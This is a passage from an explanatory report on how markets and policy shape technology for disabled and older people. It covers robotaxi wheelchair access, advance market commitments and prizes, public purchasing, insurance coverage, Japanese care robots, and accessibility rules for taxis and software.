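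In August 2026 Nevada's transport authority permitted Waymo to run 1,000 driverless vehicles in the Las Vegas area. State law requires such companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request, and most do so by hiring a company with human drivers. Days after the approval, Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, asked the authority to halt Waymo's rollout because it had no such arrangement. Waymo replied only that it would comply with the law.

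The authority told Fitzgerald that it didn't have to respond to petitions after making a decision, although Nevada law allows them within 15 days and Brickl had filed hers in time. Her complaint was narrower than the one in Washington, because a contract with an accessible taxi company could have met the legal requirement without Nevada having to wait for a new kind of vehicle. However, Brickl considers such contracts second best because the rides can cost more and take longer to arrive.

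### Whether to wait for accessible vehicles

People who want to delay robotaxis argue that a city has the most bargaining power before a company starts operating. Once thousands of people use the service every day, a threat to withdraw its permit is hard to believe. DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, has campaigned for accessible taxis and ride-hailing for more than a decade. It argues from that experience that access is possible, and that separate services are neither cheaper nor equal. Delay would also protect the remaining accessible taxis from losing more customers, and perhaps also the buses and trains that most wheelchair users can board.

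Opponents of delay argue that it withholds a working service from one group of disabled people until another group can have it too. Kagan-Kans notes that an accessible robotaxi would take a few years to design and build even if companies started today. The American Council of the Blind has urged Congress to speed up the nationwide rollout of autonomous vehicles.

Four quantities matter to the choice. Let B be the yearly gain to blind people and others who can use a standard robotaxi, and W the yearly gain to wheelchair users once they have an accessible one. Let H be the yearly harm to wheelchair users if robotaxis take business from accessible taxis in the meantime. If a city waits d years, and this brings accessible robotaxis forward by s years, waiting does more good than harm when

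s × W + d × H > d × B

If B and W are equal and H is zero, a city that waits four years does net good only if it brings accessible vehicles forward by more than four years. One city could hardly do that, especially if it limits each company to 200 vehicles, because the companies can sell their rides elsewhere. Many large cities acting together, or a national government, might be able to. If H is as large as B, waiting does no net harm even if it doesn't change the companies' plans.

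A city can reduce H without giving up B by letting robotaxis start only if the operator also pays for human-driven accessible rides with similar prices and waiting times. The American Foundation for the Blind asked for something close to this in its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026). It wanted Washington to encourage the service while requiring accessible apps and controls, a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles and, eventually, wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicles. Washington's taxi rule shows that such a condition works only as well as it is enforced.

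Rua-Mae Williams of Purdue University told Giles that companies answer criticism of driverless cars by saying the cars will help disabled people, but that the real problem is inaccessible public transport. Williams accepts that some people will need a taxi for the first or last part of a journey even where buses and trains are good.

### Incentives or immature technology

Immature technology explains much of what happened to the early pilots. Self-driving shuttles still needed an attendant, so they couldn't save a retirement community the cost of a driver, and Voyage and Optimus Ride disappeared before they could remove the attendant. Immature technology is also part of the reason wheelchair users can't ride alone, since no one has put a proven automatic restraint into a robotaxi.

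But technology doesn't explain why companies that designed their own vehicles left out the ramp, which is an old invention. The number of customers probably matters here. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week are about 26 million a year. Suppose developing a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi costs an extra $300 million and increases rides by 1 percent, and the company makes $5 on each extra ride. The extra rides would earn it $1.3 million a year. To recover the $300 million in ten years, it would need about 23 times as many rides as it has now.

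Suppose also that each of those rides is worth $30 more to the passenger than the fare. The total gain is then $35 a ride, or about $9 million a year at Waymo's present size. On these invented figures, an accessible vehicle isn't yet worth its cost, even if every dollar of benefit counts. It becomes worth developing when the service is a little over three times its present size, but the company has no commercial reason to start until the service is 23 times its present size. Incentives would cause the neglect between those two sizes, which could last for years.

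The result depends heavily on the $300 million cost. If a company includes the ramp and low floor in a vehicle's original design, the extra cost may be a fraction of that. At $60 million, an accessible vehicle would be worth developing once a company reached about two-thirds of Waymo's present size, but the company would have no commercial reason to develop one until it was almost five times as large. The Ojai and the Zoox vehicle are therefore better evidence of misdirected effort than Waymo's use of existing cars, though only the companies know how much a ramp would have added to the cost.

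The theory explains why blind passengers got robotaxis when other people did, since they can use the same car. It also fits the cases of rural towns, where each vehicle has few passengers, and wheelchair users, who need a separate design. It fits less well with retirement communities, which attracted private money first. Older people who can walk to the kerb and live in a city with robotaxis now have much the same access as anyone else, if they can pay the fare.

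## Prizes and advance market commitments

In the invented robotaxi figures, a wheelchair-accessible vehicle becomes worth developing long before any company can profit from it. A government or donor could close that gap with pull funding, which means paying only for a verified result. The simplest kind is a prize, which is money for whoever meets a goal first or best. Another is an advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any qualifying supplier, provided the product meets a stated specification.

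### How paying for results works

The funder first specifies what the product must do and for whom. It then sets the size of the reward and makes a commitment it can't easily escape, for instance by signing a contract and putting the money in a trust. When a developer submits a product, an independent body checks it against the specification, and the funder pays if it passes. If nobody succeeds, the funder loses only the cost of running the scheme.

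The commitment has to be binding, because otherwise a large buyer can cut its offer once the developer has invested. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models an AMC as a solution to this problem and finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion.

Product B, the speech aid from the earlier example, shows how large a reward has to be. It costs $60 million to develop and its users would pay $20 million, so a developer who is certain to succeed needs at least $40 million more. Suppose instead that the developer has a 50 percent chance of success, and gets nothing if it fails. It will then go ahead only if the reward R satisfies

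0.5 × (R + $20m) ≥ $60m

so R must be at least $100 million. A developer who can stop early needs less. If it learns after spending $20 million whether its approach works, its average cost falls to $40 million and a reward of $60 million is enough. Competition raises the figure again, because a developer who expects a rival to win half the time faces the same odds as one whose technology fails half the time.

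B's users would gain $150 million, so a 50 percent chance of B is worth $75 million, more than the attempt would cost. Below a 40 percent chance, the attempt isn't worth making. A reward of $130 million, the part of B's value that its users can't pay for, would lead a developer to try if the chance was at least 40 percent and not otherwise.

The funder could pay the $40 million as a prize, or as an AMC that adds $800 to the $400 paid by each of 50,000 users. If only 10,000 people bought the aid, the AMC would cost the funder $8 million, while the prize would still cost $40 million. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) recommend this kind of shared payment as a market test for products far from completion, since such a product may meet a technical specification and still not be what people need. AMCs usually cap the price, so the developer can't take the subsidy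 and then charge more than poor users can pay.

### Paying for effort or for success

Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work whether or not it succeeds. If B has a 50 percent chance of success, a $50 million grant would work as well as a $100 million reward paid only on success. Either way, the funder would pay $50 million on average, and the developer would expect another $10 million in revenue on average.

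Grants require the funder to judge whether an idea will work, while pull funding, such as a prize or an advance market commitment, leaves that judgment to developers, who usually know more. A developer that privately puts its chance of success at 10 percent will ignore a $100 million reward, but it may still apply for a grant that pays its engineers' salaries. Pull funding therefore suits a funder who can describe the result but doesn't know who can achieve it. It can also help the very small groups that the tax credit for rare-disease drugs misses, because the funder can make the reward as large as the shortfall in revenue.

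Grants work better when nobody can yet write a specification, or when the result is useful to many developers but none would pay for it alone. The University of Illinois's shared recordings of impaired speech are an example. Grants also help teams that have no money to spend before they win a prize.

A successful programme often needs both research funding and advance purchase commitments. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed began ordering COVID-19 vaccines before the FDA had authorised any of them. It agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, and its vaccine orders totalled $29.2 billion. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, conclude that these orders probably sped up research and delivery. But the companies also drew on decades of publicly funded research,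 and demand for a vaccine would have been enormous even without the orders.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, for which no vaccine existed. For the first AMC, donors chose an easier target, pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections. It killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, according to the World Health Organization. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and vaccines against the strains common in poorer countries were in late trials. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the AMC opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

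Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. Planners expected the 73 eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised a share of that supply received the same share of the $1.5 billion. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent, which entitled each of them to $225 million, paid as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses. If the money had not been tied to promised supply, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

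By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi was paying $2.90 a dose by then, while the US government paid $137.

The estimate of 700,000 lives saved is for the vaccines themselves, and some of those children would have received a vaccine without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the AMC, acknowledge that nobody knows when. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had caught up as slowly as rotavirus coverage did, about 67 million fewer babies would have been vaccinated and more than 12 million additional DALYs would have been lost.

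This compares only two vaccines, and other differences between them may explain part of the gap. An independent evaluation published by Gavi also found that the AMC probably raised coverage, but that demand could plausibly have been high anyway because the disease was so common.

Kremer and colleagues also argue that the vaccine was such good value, at $83 per DALY averted, that the AMC was worthwhile if it had even a small chance of speeding up adoption. *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness* (Chen, 2024) weakens that argument somewhat, because it puts the cost at $851 per DALY, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

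### Whether the donors paid for something already on its way

The main criticism is that the AMC rewarded companies for vaccines they had nearly finished. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that poorer countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, not a shortage of research. GSK and Pfizer received 82 percent of the money. The only new vaccine to arrive while the AMC was running came from the Serum Institute of India, which got 5 percent and had also received substantial push funding.

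Supply also fell short because the companies built only enough capacity for their contracts, which relied on forecasts that proved too low. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

Defenders reply that when a vaccine is nearly ready, the difficult part is getting companies to build enough factories, and the AMC helped with that. Shortages were worse for rotavirus vaccine, which had no AMC. They also defend the price, because offering too much only costs money, whereas children die if a company refuses an offer that is too low. On one set of assumptions, Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal. They concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less.

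The reply successfully defends the spending, but it drops the claim that the AMC caused much invention. The pneumococcal record is fairly good evidence that a promise to buy can get an almost finished product to poor people sooner, but it is very little evidence about whether such a promise can bring about a product that nobody has started to develop.

Kremer has since argued for more distant targets, which carry less risk of overpaying a company for work it has already done. In the Center for Global Development's *Accelerating Innovation for Climate and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a recorded event, he suggested choosing something extremely valuable and setting the reward at a tenth or a fifteenth of its social value. The rule suits products that are worth far more than they cost to develop. For B, the reward would be $10 million to $15 million, too little to attract any developer. But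 political pressure favours near targets, because companies with an almost finished product lobby for them and politicians want results while they are still in office.

### Frontier and carbon removal

Companies have also used advance market commitments to buy carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. Carbon removal benefits everyone a little, so it has few natural customers. In June 2026 a group of buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic added $915 million to Frontier, a joint fund started in 2022, bringing its total commitments to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) lists the buyers.

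By October 2026 Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.8 million tons of carbon removal, or $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered about 92,000 tons, or 5 percent. The amount delivered is many times what the industry had removed by 2021, but it is too early to know whether most of the contracts will succeed.

### Three prizes for assistive and mobility technology

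Funders have tried prizes for disabled and older people on a much smaller scale.

| Prize | Purse | Entrants | Winner | Did the winning product reach users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive Design Challenge | $5m | 47 eligible applications | Purdue University's accessible vehicle interior | No, it was a demonstration model |
| Mobility Unlimited Challenge | $4m | More than 80 teams | Phoenix Instinct's smart wheelchair | Yes, in small numbers |
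| Longitude Prize on Dementia | £4.4m | 175 teams | CrossSense's smart glasses | Not yet, with release planned for early 2027 |

The US transport department ran the Inclusive Design Challenge to make self-driving vehicles usable by disabled people. Mass Transit's *USDOT awards $41 million to improve transportation design and access* reports that ten semifinalists, including Waymo, received $300,000 each for written proposals. Purdue then won $1 million for a life-sized model with an automatic ramp and a device that secures a wheelchair without help. The model didn't drive, and Purdue's researchers planned to study later what would change on the road.

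The second prize, $700,000, went to AbleLink, which makes travel software for people with cognitive disabilities. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Inclusive Design Challenge*, AbleLink has added features from its entry to an app already in use, and people throughout Tennessee use its training system. Purdue, by contrast, needed a carmaker to adopt its design. A $1 million prize was unlikely to persuade one if an accessible robotaxi costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

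Toyota's charitable foundation launched the Mobility Unlimited Challenge in 2017, a prize for technology to help people with paralysed legs. Phoenix Instinct, a small Scottish company led by the wheelchair user Andrew Slorance, won $1 million in December 2020. Its carbon-fibre wheelchair shifted its own centre of gravity, helped the user push and braked on hills (Toyota's *Mobility Unlimited Challenge Winner Receives $1M for Ultra-lightweight Intelligent Wheelchair* (2020)).

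Slorance did bring the chair to market, but it took years and the product changed. In 2023 the company obtained a public grant of up to £79,500 to help it start manufacturing (Highlands and Islands Enterprise, *Funding award for smart wheelchair manufacturing facility in Moray*, 2023). The chair went on sale at £12,000 without the self-adjusting centre of gravity, and the company planned to make only small numbers (New Mobility, *Phoenix i is the First Wheelchair with Integrated Power Assist*). The judges' criteria had included affordability, but few wheelchair users can pay £12,000 themselves.

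The Longitude Prize on Dementia invited entries in 2022 for technology to help people in the early stages of dementia live independently. In March 2026 CrossSense won £1 million for software that runs on smart glasses, recognises objects and people, and talks the wearer through tasks such as making tea. *AI smart glasses companion announced as winner*, from Nesta, the foundation that ran the competition, says the money will help CrossSense release the product in early 2027.

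De Poli, Knapp and colleagues evaluated the five finalists for the judges. *Innovation by Design* (2026) warns that a well-designed device can still fail if people with dementia or their carers can't use it with confidence. Councils and care homes may also struggle to buy it or fit it into their routines. The researchers regard these problems as separate from the one the prize set out to solve.

None of the three competitions was a pure test of pull funding. In each, at least 60 percent of the prize money went to semifinalists or finalists before the judges chose a winner. The Longitude Prize, for example, gave 24 teams £80,000 each and five finalists £300,000 each, according to Alzheimer's Society's *Supporting the Longitude Prize on Dementia*. The judges awarded the final sum before the winning product went on sale. The competitions show that modest sums attract many teams to a neglected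 field, but they provide little evidence about what a large payment for actual use would achieve.

### The Market Shaping Accelerator's list

Much larger schemes still need donors. The Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group whose leaders include Kremer and Glennerster, designed the seven projects that CGD proposed to AI donors in August 2026. All are pull mechanisms, together worth $10 billion to $12 billion.

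| Target | Size of commitment |
|---|---|
| Universal COVID-19 vaccine | $4.7bn–$6.4bn |
| Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses | About $3.5bn |
| New uses of generic drugs for common US diseases | About $1bn per drug and disease |
| Vaccine to reduce methane from livestock | About $700m |
| Test for blood infections in newborn babies | $60m |
| New uses of drugs for neglected diseases | $30m–$50m per drug and disease |
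| Sensors for safe drinking water | About $12m |

Only the projects for the newborn test and the water sensors were already seeking funding. The two pandemic projects account for more than four-fifths of the total. The list includes nothing for accessibility or ageing. A 2023 University of Chicago list also concentrated on climate and pandemics.

The size of a commitment for disabled people is unlikely to be the obstacle, since B would need $40 million to $100 million, similar to the amount for the newborn test. A more likely obstacle is that other projects promise more benefit per dollar.

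CGD also proposes a permanent institution, an "AMC bank", to run AMCs. The World Bank held the donors' money for the pneumococcal AMC, but many smaller schemes either don't justify their own trust fund or fall outside a development bank's remit. The AMC bank would use standard contracts, hold the money, arrange independent checks and pay the winners. Nobody has settled who would host it.

Such an institution could matter more for small groups than for pandemics. Every AMC takes lawyers' and economists' time, whatever its size, so pull funding has a fixed cost of its own. A $3.5 billion scheme can absorb that cost, but it might make a $2 million scheme for a few thousand deafblind people impractical unless a standing body had already done most of the legal and economic work.

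### Designing a commitment for an AI aid

An AI product may meet a specification without helping anyone, whereas a vaccine that passes its trials will usually protect people. If a funder offers $40 million for software that recognises 90 percent of words in a set of recordings of impaired speech, a developer can qualify with software that is tuned to those recordings or too slow for conversation. The funder can make this harder by keeping the test recordings secret and having disabled people try the product at home for several weeks.

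Paying the developer per user gives further protection when users are charged for the aid, since people won't buy one that doesn't work. But a charge excludes some of the poorest users, so Kremer and colleagues advise keeping it low. A funder that wants the aid to be free could pay the developer for each person who still uses it after six months, and interview a random sample to check that the users are real.

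Another difficulty is that AI progresses so fast that the need for an AI aid can change within a year, while the pneumococcal contracts ran for ten. Zoom's ordinary recogniser, for instance, soon made fewer errors on the University of Illinois recordings than the best entry in the competition that used them. A funder who had promised a large sum for matching that entry might have paid for something that was coming anyway, as critics say the vaccine donors did.

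Short rounds with a new specification each time reduce that risk. A rule that the aid must beat the best ordinary product on the day of payment also reduces it, though developers who expect ordinary products to catch up may not enter. A broad goal also lasts longer than a technical one. The Longitude Prize opened two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its aim of helping people live independently still made sense in 2026. But judges have to interpret a broad goal, so developers can't be sure what will win.

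An advance market commitment discourages developers from building prototypes that win prizes but are never sold, because the developer earns nothing until people have the product. A prize can work similarly if the funder holds back most of the money until the product is on sale and a set number of people use it. The contract can also require the winner to publish its code if it stops selling or supporting the product, so that others can continue the work, as they did after Microsoft closed Soundscape. These terms don't help much if the councils and insurers that usually buy such aids won't pay for them once the subsidy runs out.

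However, a small team may run out of money while it waits to be paid. Frontier addresses this by paying some early-stage suppliers in advance and by signing contracts with larger ones that promise payment on delivery, which they can show to lenders. Early payment moves the risk back to the funder. Frontier's *AB 1305 Disclosure* states that buyers who pay in advance have no recourse if the supplier fails to deliver. Waiting is less of a problem where general-purpose AI has made an aid cheap to build, because a team that needs $20,000 may be able to find it without borrowing.

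A funder can combine early grants with payment per user, at some extra cost. Suppose it gives ten teams $500,000 each to build a prototype of B, and one of them completes the aid. That team still needs $39.5 million from the funder, or $790 for each of 50,000 users. The funder spends $44.5 million in total, compared with $40 million if it had known from the start which team would succeed.

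## Public purchasing, insurance coverage and accessibility rules

Prizes and advance market commitments need somebody to set up a fund, but governments can also create demand through things they already do. They can buy a product for the people who need it, require insurers to cover it, or require every seller in a market to serve disabled customers.

### Who would pay for product B

The speech aid costs $60 million to develop and nothing to supply, and 50,000 people would use it. If a payer gives the developer $1,200 per user, the developer breaks even and users pay nothing. If users pay the $400 they can afford, the payer adds only $800 per user. The table divides the full $60 million among hypothetical numbers of payers.

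| Route | Who pays | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| A government buys B | 150 million taxpayers | $0.40 |
| An insurer has to cover B | 29 million members | $2.07 |
| A phone maker has to build B into its phones | 10 million customers | $6.00 |

Taxes usually take more from people with high incomes, while insurance premiums and phone prices often don't. If competition stops a phone maker from raising its prices to cover the cost of an accessibility rule, its shareholders pay instead. Such a rule needs no public budget, so politicians find it attractive and can easily overlook its cost.

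Rules can also make several companies each pay the same fixed cost. If three phone makers each had to develop their own version of B, they would spend a total of $180 million on something worth $150 million to its users. Such a rule works better if one company can develop the aid and license it to the others.

As with an advance market commitment, a public buyer or insurer has to promise the $1,200 before development starts.

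### Bulk buying of hearing aids

Britain's National Health Service lends people hearing aids for free, and fits and repairs them. It moved from analogue to digital aids between 2000 and 2005, and its bulk orders brought the price below £100 an aid, when private customers often paid £1,000 or more. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which buys about a fifth of the hearing aids sold in America, paid roughly $400 each in the mid-2010s, while other customers paid about $2,400.

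Retail prices usually include fitting, so these comparisons exaggerate the saving. If the device makes up a third of the retail price, as one estimate suggests, veterans' hearing aids cost about half as much as other people's.

Hearing-aid uptake is higher in Britain, but by less than the price difference might suggest. In the industry's surveys, about 53 percent of British people who reported hearing loss had aids in 2022, compared with 39 percent in the latest American survey. Other differences between the countries may explain some of the gap. Nearly half of the British group still had no aids even though they could have had them free, which fits the American evidence that price is only part of the problem.

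Bulk buying works well for hearing aids partly because manufacturers can recover their research costs from private customers. Product B would have no private customers, so its developer would lose money if a public buyer bargained as hard as the NHS does over hearing aids. Public purchasing is therefore better at delivering existing products than at encouraging new ones, unless the buyer commits to a price early.

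Public coverage also depends on budgets. In 2015 the NHS body for North Staffordshire stopped offering free hearing aids to most people with mild hearing loss, although the aids cost no more than before.

### Federal software purchases

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that disabled employees and disabled members of the public can use. Software companies only have to comply if they want federal customers, but a company that makes its program work with screen readers to win a federal contract will normally sell the same version to everybody else.

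Compliance is poor. The General Services Administration's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* gives agencies an average of 1.96 out of 5 for how accessible their technology is. Only 37 percent of the public web pages that agencies listed as their most viewed fully met the standard. A page fails if it has a single fault, so disabled people may still be able to use some of the failing pages.

Agencies are better at asking for accessibility than at checking for it. They scored 3.44 for including it in purchasing, but 2.00 for testing and repairs. Fewer than 30 percent of agencies almost always verified that suppliers had delivered what the contract required. Among agencies that had figures, only about 5 percent of software had been tested in the past year, and less than half of the tested software fully conformed. Most agencies didn't ask disabled people to try products before release.

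A supplier has little reason to meet a requirement that nobody checks. Suppose making a program accessible costs $1 million, and failing an inspection would cost the supplier $5 million in profit. The supplier gains by doing the work only if the chance of an inspection is above 20 percent.

The agencies reported all these figures themselves. The General Services Administration warns that agencies which test more of their technology tend to report worse results, and that changes to the survey rule out comparisons with earlier years. The report therefore can't show whether compliance is improving. It also doesn't measure how much federal purchasing has improved the accessibility of commercial software, which may be the law's largest benefit.

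### How insurance coverage steers invention

A coverage rule can influence invention more than a single purchase does because it also applies to products nobody has developed yet. Bagley, Chandra and Frakt (2015), in *Correcting Signals for Innovation in Health Care*, argue that American health insurance sends developers the message "if you build it, we will pay for it."

Courts and state laws make it hard for insurers to refuse a treatment that a doctor considers medically necessary. Medicare interprets its governing law as preventing it from considering cost, and private insurers tend to follow Medicare. An insurer could in theory sell a cheaper plan that left out expensive treatments of little value. But its customers could switch to a more generous plan when they became ill, and that plan would then have to raise its premiums sharply. Insurers therefore cover much the same treatments,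 and developers have little reason to ask whether a small improvement is worth its cost.

By 2011, almost a third of Medicare's spending on doctors and hospital outpatient departments went to technologies it had not paid for a decade earlier. The calculation relies on billing codes, so an old procedure with a new code counts as new technology. It also doesn't measure how much of the spending was worthwhile.

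A clearer example of waste is a bone marrow treatment for breast cancer. Insurers resisted paying for it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then gave in to legal pressure. Later trials found that it did not extend patients' lives any more than standard chemotherapy did.

The amount of waste depends partly on how welfare is measured. Bagley and colleagues point out that someone earning $400,000 would want to spend more than eight times as much on health care as someone earning $50,000, yet both have to buy plans that cover the same treatments. The poorer person therefore has too much insurance if welfare is measured by willingness to pay. If it is measured in QALYs, an effective treatment counts equally for both people, and the waste is limited to treatments that do little for their cost.

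According to the article, some people would also pay more for plans that covered things insurers don't consider medically necessary. Many assistive devices fall into this category. Medicare would pay for an ordinary powered wheelchair but not for the iBOT's ability to climb stairs. American insurance may therefore lead to too many slightly better drugs and too few devices that help people live independently.

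One remedy is for payers to consider both benefit and cost. Bagley and colleagues want Congress to let Medicare refuse expensive treatments with insignificant benefits. They also suggest trials of reference pricing, in which the insurer pays one price for all treatments with a similar effect, and patients who choose a more expensive one pay the difference. A payer that valued a QALY at $100,000 would pay $1,200 for B if each user gained at least 0.012 QALYs, or between four and five days of full health. It could apply the same test to a drug or a wheelchair.

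Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe approved health apps, and public insurers have to pay for them. A developer can list an app provisionally while it gathers evidence that the app works, and it sets its own price for the first year. This gives small companies early revenue, but insurers complain that they have paid high prices for apps with no proven benefit.

### Subsidised robots in Japanese nursing homes

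Japan's subsidies for care robots are a rare case in which researchers have measured the effects on both staff and residents. The government regulates nursing homes' prices, so a home can't raise its fees to cover the cost of a robot. In 2015 some prefectures began to share that cost, typically paying half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

The limit favours cheap devices. It covers half the price of a $2,000 sensor but only 5 percent of the price of a $20,000 lifting machine. In 2017, 15 percent of homes had robots that monitored residents, for example to detect falls, while 8 percent had robots that helped staff lift people.

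Simply comparing nursing homes with and without robots would mislead, because well-managed homes may be better at both adopting technology and keeping staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home. Prefectures with larger plans had more homes with robots but otherwise looked similar to the rest.

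In a sample of 857 nursing homes, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by an estimated 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent. All the increase was in staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and get fewer benefits. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Revenue didn't grow faster, possibly because most homes were already nearly full.

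The finding that robots didn't replace staff is more credible than the estimated 28 percent increase in staff. An average home had 42 care workers, so the increase would be about 12 people, which is a lot to attribute to devices subsidized at $1,000 each. The simple comparison showed only 3 to 8 percent more staff. The survey also counted people rather than hours, so some homes may have divided the same work among more part-time employees.

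A separate study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that as robots did more of some tasks, care workers moved toward tasks that need human contact. Homes that adopted robots used physical restraints less, and fewer of their residents had pressure sores. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Some of those falls may have happened because residents were walking more. A payer that counted only staff time would miss both the benefits to residents and the risk of falls.

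Neither study tests whether the subsidies led companies to invent better robots. Japan has also subsidised the robots' development since 2013, so the effects of the two policies would be hard to separate.

### Taxis and ride-hailing

Television captions show how well an accessibility rule can work. In the 1980s, a deaf American who wanted captions had to buy a separate decoder for about $200. A 1990 law required nearly all new televisions to have a built-in decoder from July 1993, and mass-produced decoders added no more than a few dollars to the price of a set.

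Adding a ramp to a taxi costs much more, and American law requires less of taxi companies. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, a driver can't refuse or overcharge a disabled person who can use an ordinary car, and has to help stow a folding wheelchair. But a taxi company doesn't have to buy accessible cars. If it buys a new van, the van has to be accessible unless the company already gives wheelchair users an equivalent service, so a company can avoid this requirement by buying only cars.

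Even the ban on refusing passengers is hard to enforce. In September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs. Uber denied the allegation.

Since July 2019, California has required ride-hailing companies to collect 10 cents from passengers on every trip for an accessible transport fund. A company can keep some or all of that money if it provides enough accessible service itself, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

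In the programme's first quarter, companies completed only 19 percent of requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. From July 2023 to June 2024 they completed 60 percent, according to the state regulator CPUC's *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* (2025). They provided 91,056 accessible trips that year, up from 37,879 the year before. However, the completion rate had been higher in 2022, at 76 percent, and wheelchair users often waited at least ten minutes longer than other passengers. *California's Access for All program*, an assessment by Seamless Bay Area, which campaigns for better public transport, also finds that many people still don't know about the service.

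Each accessible trip cost the programme about $158, equal to the fees from nearly 1,600 ordinary rides. For someone who takes 100 accessible trips a year, the cost is $15,800. To justify that cost, a public body that values a QALY at $100,000 would need the trips to add almost 0.16 QALYs a year, or about two months in full health. That is a large gain, though some users may achieve it, for instance if the service lets them keep a job.

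Supporters of the service could reply that vehicles are expensive when they spend much of the day waiting, and that each trip will cost less as more people use it. The figures partly support this. Since the programme began, the cost per trip has fallen by 64 percent at Lyft and 20 percent at Uber. But in the latest year, the overall cost per trip fell by only 4 percent even though the number of trips more than doubled.

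A stronger reply is that disabled people have a right to use a service open to everyone else, regardless of how many QALYs their rides add. Someone who accepts this can still ask whether another method would provide the same access for less money. CPUC reports that a law signed in October 2025 extends California's programme until January 2032.

A fleet quota puts the cost on vehicle owners instead. Since 2000, every black cab in London has had to be wheelchair-accessible, so a wheelchair user can hail one in the street. The requirement doesn't apply to Uber drivers' cars. The number of black cabs has fallen from about 22,000 in the mid-2010s to fewer than 15,000. The pandemic and stricter emission rules contributed, but a quota that covers only one kind of taxi also gives competing services a cost advantage.

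New York agreed in 2013 to make half of its yellow taxis accessible by 2020 but missed the target, and in 2024 a federal judge ordered the city to do more to meet it. Its more flexible rules for ride-hailing let a company either use accessible vehicles for a quarter of its trips or show that wheelchair users get a ride within set waiting times. The second option lets companies share a small accessible fleet, which costs less than meeting a quota if most of the required vehicles would rarely carry a wheelchair user.

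### Rules for websites, phones and apps

Accessibility rules are usually cheaper to follow in software, because a company can fix a fault once for every user. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to products such as computers, smartphones and ticket machines, and to services such as banking and online shopping. It covers any company that sells these in the EU, so one accessible design can serve a market of about 450 million people. Service businesses with fewer than ten employees and low turnover are exempt, and larger companies can argue that a particular change would be a disproportionate burden.

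The act makes mass-market products usable by more people, but it doesn't require anyone to invent a specialised aid. For example, a phone that takes voice commands has to offer another way to give those commands, but it doesn't have to understand someone with severely impaired speech, as B's users need it to.

It is too early to say how much the act has achieved. Some older equipment can stay in use for years, and each country enforces the law separately. French disability organisations began legal action against four large grocery retailers within months of the deadline, which suggests some well-known companies were not ready.

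The United States has delayed its closest equivalent for public services. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted a technical standard for state and local governments' websites and apps. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until April 2026 to comply. Four days before the deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027 for these governments and to 26 April 2028 for smaller ones. The Department of Health and Human Services made a similar one-year extension for organisations it funds.

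The Department of Justice said it had overestimated what governments' staff and technology could do. In particular, it said generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content on a large scale. School associations had warned that they lacked money and staff, and one feared that a rushed deadline would lead to "procedural box-checking".

The National Federation of the Blind had argued against a delay. It said the rule was a compromise after 14 years of discussion, and that a government facing an undue burden already had a legal defence. The department replied that preparing such a defence also takes time and may mean going to court. It acknowledged that, during the delay, disabled people might have to request accessible copies of documents and wait for them.

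Governments also have to make sure the software they buy or license meets the standard. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, warns that the timeline is now tight, although the extension first looked like a respite. Section 508's record suggests that writing the standard into contracts will achieve little unless governments also test the software they receive.

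### When rules backfire

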